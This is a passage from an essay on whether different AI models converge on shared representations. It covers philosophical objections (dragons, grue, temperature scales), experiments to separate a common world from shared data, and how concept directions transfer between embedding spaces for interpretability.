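Their arguments are against the last claim. Many words and pictures with a place in the shared structure are not about anything real. English *dragon* is close to *serpent* and *monster*, and Portuguese *dragão* is close to *serpente* and *monstro*, so the word has similar neighbors in both spaces even though dragons do not exist. Words such as *if* and *the* also have stable positions without standing for things.

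Other words describe the world as it appears to us. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. Agreement between two languages about *hot* and *cold* may therefore reflect how human bodies sense temperature as much as temperature itself.

Their last argument uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. *Grue* looks like an artificial concept because its definition mentions a date. But if we start with *grue* and its counterpart *bleen*, which swaps the two colours, the definition of *green* needs the date instead. Which concept counts as simple depends on the vocabulary we start with. So even if all human languages shared the concept *green*, that would not show that reality is divided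 up that way. The point also applies to the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues rely on, since networks that share a standard of simplicity could converge because of that standard.

These arguments work against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues may not need that claim. Landau and Keren point out a more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. This reading can accommodate dragons, because the people who write about dragons and draw them help generate the data. But it also means that the reality being modeled includes human culture and imagination. Landau and Keren also note that Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading when they compare their hypothesis to convergent realism.

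Ideal learners with different contrastive objectives end up with different distances, and neither learner is mistaken. This is a further problem for the idea of one correct representation. Temperature scales are similar. Going from 5°C to 10°C doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50. Ramidi and Scharp use this example to show that "hotter" describes something objective, while "twice as hot" does not. By the same reasoning, if the best representations agree only up to a linear map, it is not an objective fact that *cat* is closer to *dog* than to *car*, because a linear map can reverse that order.

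The best representation may also depend on the task. To detect sarcasm, a system may need the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript lacks. Ramidi and Scharp cite experiments by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which pushing two modalities towards a common geometry sometimes worsened performance, because each modality had information that the other did not.

### One world or one internet

Ramidi and Scharp propose that the structure is shared because people made the data. The world affects human experience, and people then produce texts, photographs and recordings with similar patterns. For example, one person might photograph a dog in a park and another might write a description of it. Both records reflect the same dog, as well as what each person found worth recording.

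This explanation is hard to separate from less interesting ones. Embedding spaces may be similar because the models learned from the same web pages, because people labelled the training images with words, or because the training objectives give embeddings a similar shape whatever the data. Contrastive training, for example, spreads embeddings over a sphere regardless of the subject matter.

None of these factors explains all the agreement. An image model trained without labels and a language model trained on text share no training files, yet a rotation fitted to known pairs matches their concepts far better than chance. Cserháti and Berend found that word spaces can also match closely without shared text. Still, separate files can come from a common human source. Standard cameras record the wavelengths that people see, usually from human eye level, and audio equipment is built around human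 hearing. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about based on the same interests.

Comparisons in which one side's data do not come from people are therefore especially useful. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Kumar and colleagues predicted how people describe an odour from the chemical properties of the molecule. The predictions scored 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Overlap in internet data could not explain this result, because the chemical measurements do not depend on what people write. But successful prediction is a much weaker relation than isomorphism.

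They also cite a comparison of people and macaques by Cichy and colleagues. Both species looked at the same 92 pictures, and within about a seventh of a second of a picture appearing, recordings from the two showed similar patterns of which pictures resembled each other. Macaques do not learn from internet text, so it cannot explain the match, but their visual systems are closely related to ours.

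Controlled experiments could better separate the explanations. Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world in which the researchers know every hidden factor. The researchers would generate images, sounds and descriptions from it, train a separate model on each, and check whether the models recover the true structure. One control would be to train the models on two different simulated worlds, such as one where cats live with dogs and one where cats live in garages. Any remaining agreement between models trained on different worlds would have to come from the training method.

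The table gives the level of agreement that each explanation predicts, if it is the only cause.

| Experiment | Common world | Shared documents | Similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, separate documents, same objective | High | Low | High |
| Same world, same documents, different objectives | High | High | Low |
| Different simulated worlds, same objective | Low | Low | High |

Agreement probably has a mix of causes, so the useful result would be how far it falls in each experiment. Deleting duplicates is not enough to separate the documents, since two articles about the same event may draw on one press release. The different objectives would also need to capture the relevant information equally well, or a drop in agreement could mean only that one model had learned less.

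### What a map would offer interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it works. They often look for a concept direction, a vector whose dot product with an embedding indicates how strongly a concept is present. Finding one usually takes labelled examples and careful checking. If a known map relates two models' spaces, researchers could use it to transfer the direction from one model to the other instead of finding it again.

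If the map between two spaces is a rotation, a concept's direction rotates with the embeddings. Under other linear maps, how a direction transforms depends on how it is used. If XA = Y, a direction p that measures a concept in the first space becomes A⁻¹p in the second. A difference between two embeddings, which researchers might add to a model's activity to strengthen a concept, is multiplied by A, as the embeddings are.

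The example of *dog* at (1, 0), *cat* at (0.8, 0.6) and *car* at (0, 1) shows what happens if they confuse the two. Suppose the direction (1, 1) picks out cats, and the map triples the second coordinate.

| Word | Score in the first space | Second space, using A⁻¹p | Second space, treating p as an embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *cat* | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| *car* | 1 | 1 | 9 |

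With the wrong rule, the detector for cats responds most strongly to *car*.

A concept may fail to transfer between two embedding spaces even when the overall fit is good. If a concept direction accounts for 0.1% of the total squared length of the embeddings, its absence from the second space could add only about 0.03 to the relative error. Researchers may care most about rare concepts, such as an intention to deceive, which are easy to lose this way. Conversely, two spaces that are far from isomorphic may still share one direction well enough to transfer it. Each transferred concept therefore needs its own test on new examples.

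Similar geometry also does not show that two models compute or behave alike. Suppose two assistants have identical embeddings for statements, with true and false ones clearly separated, but one assistant repeats the true statements and the other repeats the false ones. Every measure of similarity between their embedding spaces would give a perfect score, because the models differ in how their later parts use the embeddings. Landau and Keren argue more generally that what a state represents depends partly on the parts of the system that use it, and they recommend tracing those parts directly.

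Researchers can test this by strengthening a concept direction in the first model, noting how its answers change, and then doing the same with the transferred direction in the second. If the answers change in the same way, the two models use the direction similarly, at least for those questions. If the direction detects the concept in the second model but strengthening it has no effect, the information is present but that model may not use it. This test is close to Williams's condition for representation, since it checks whether the structure contributes to what the model does.
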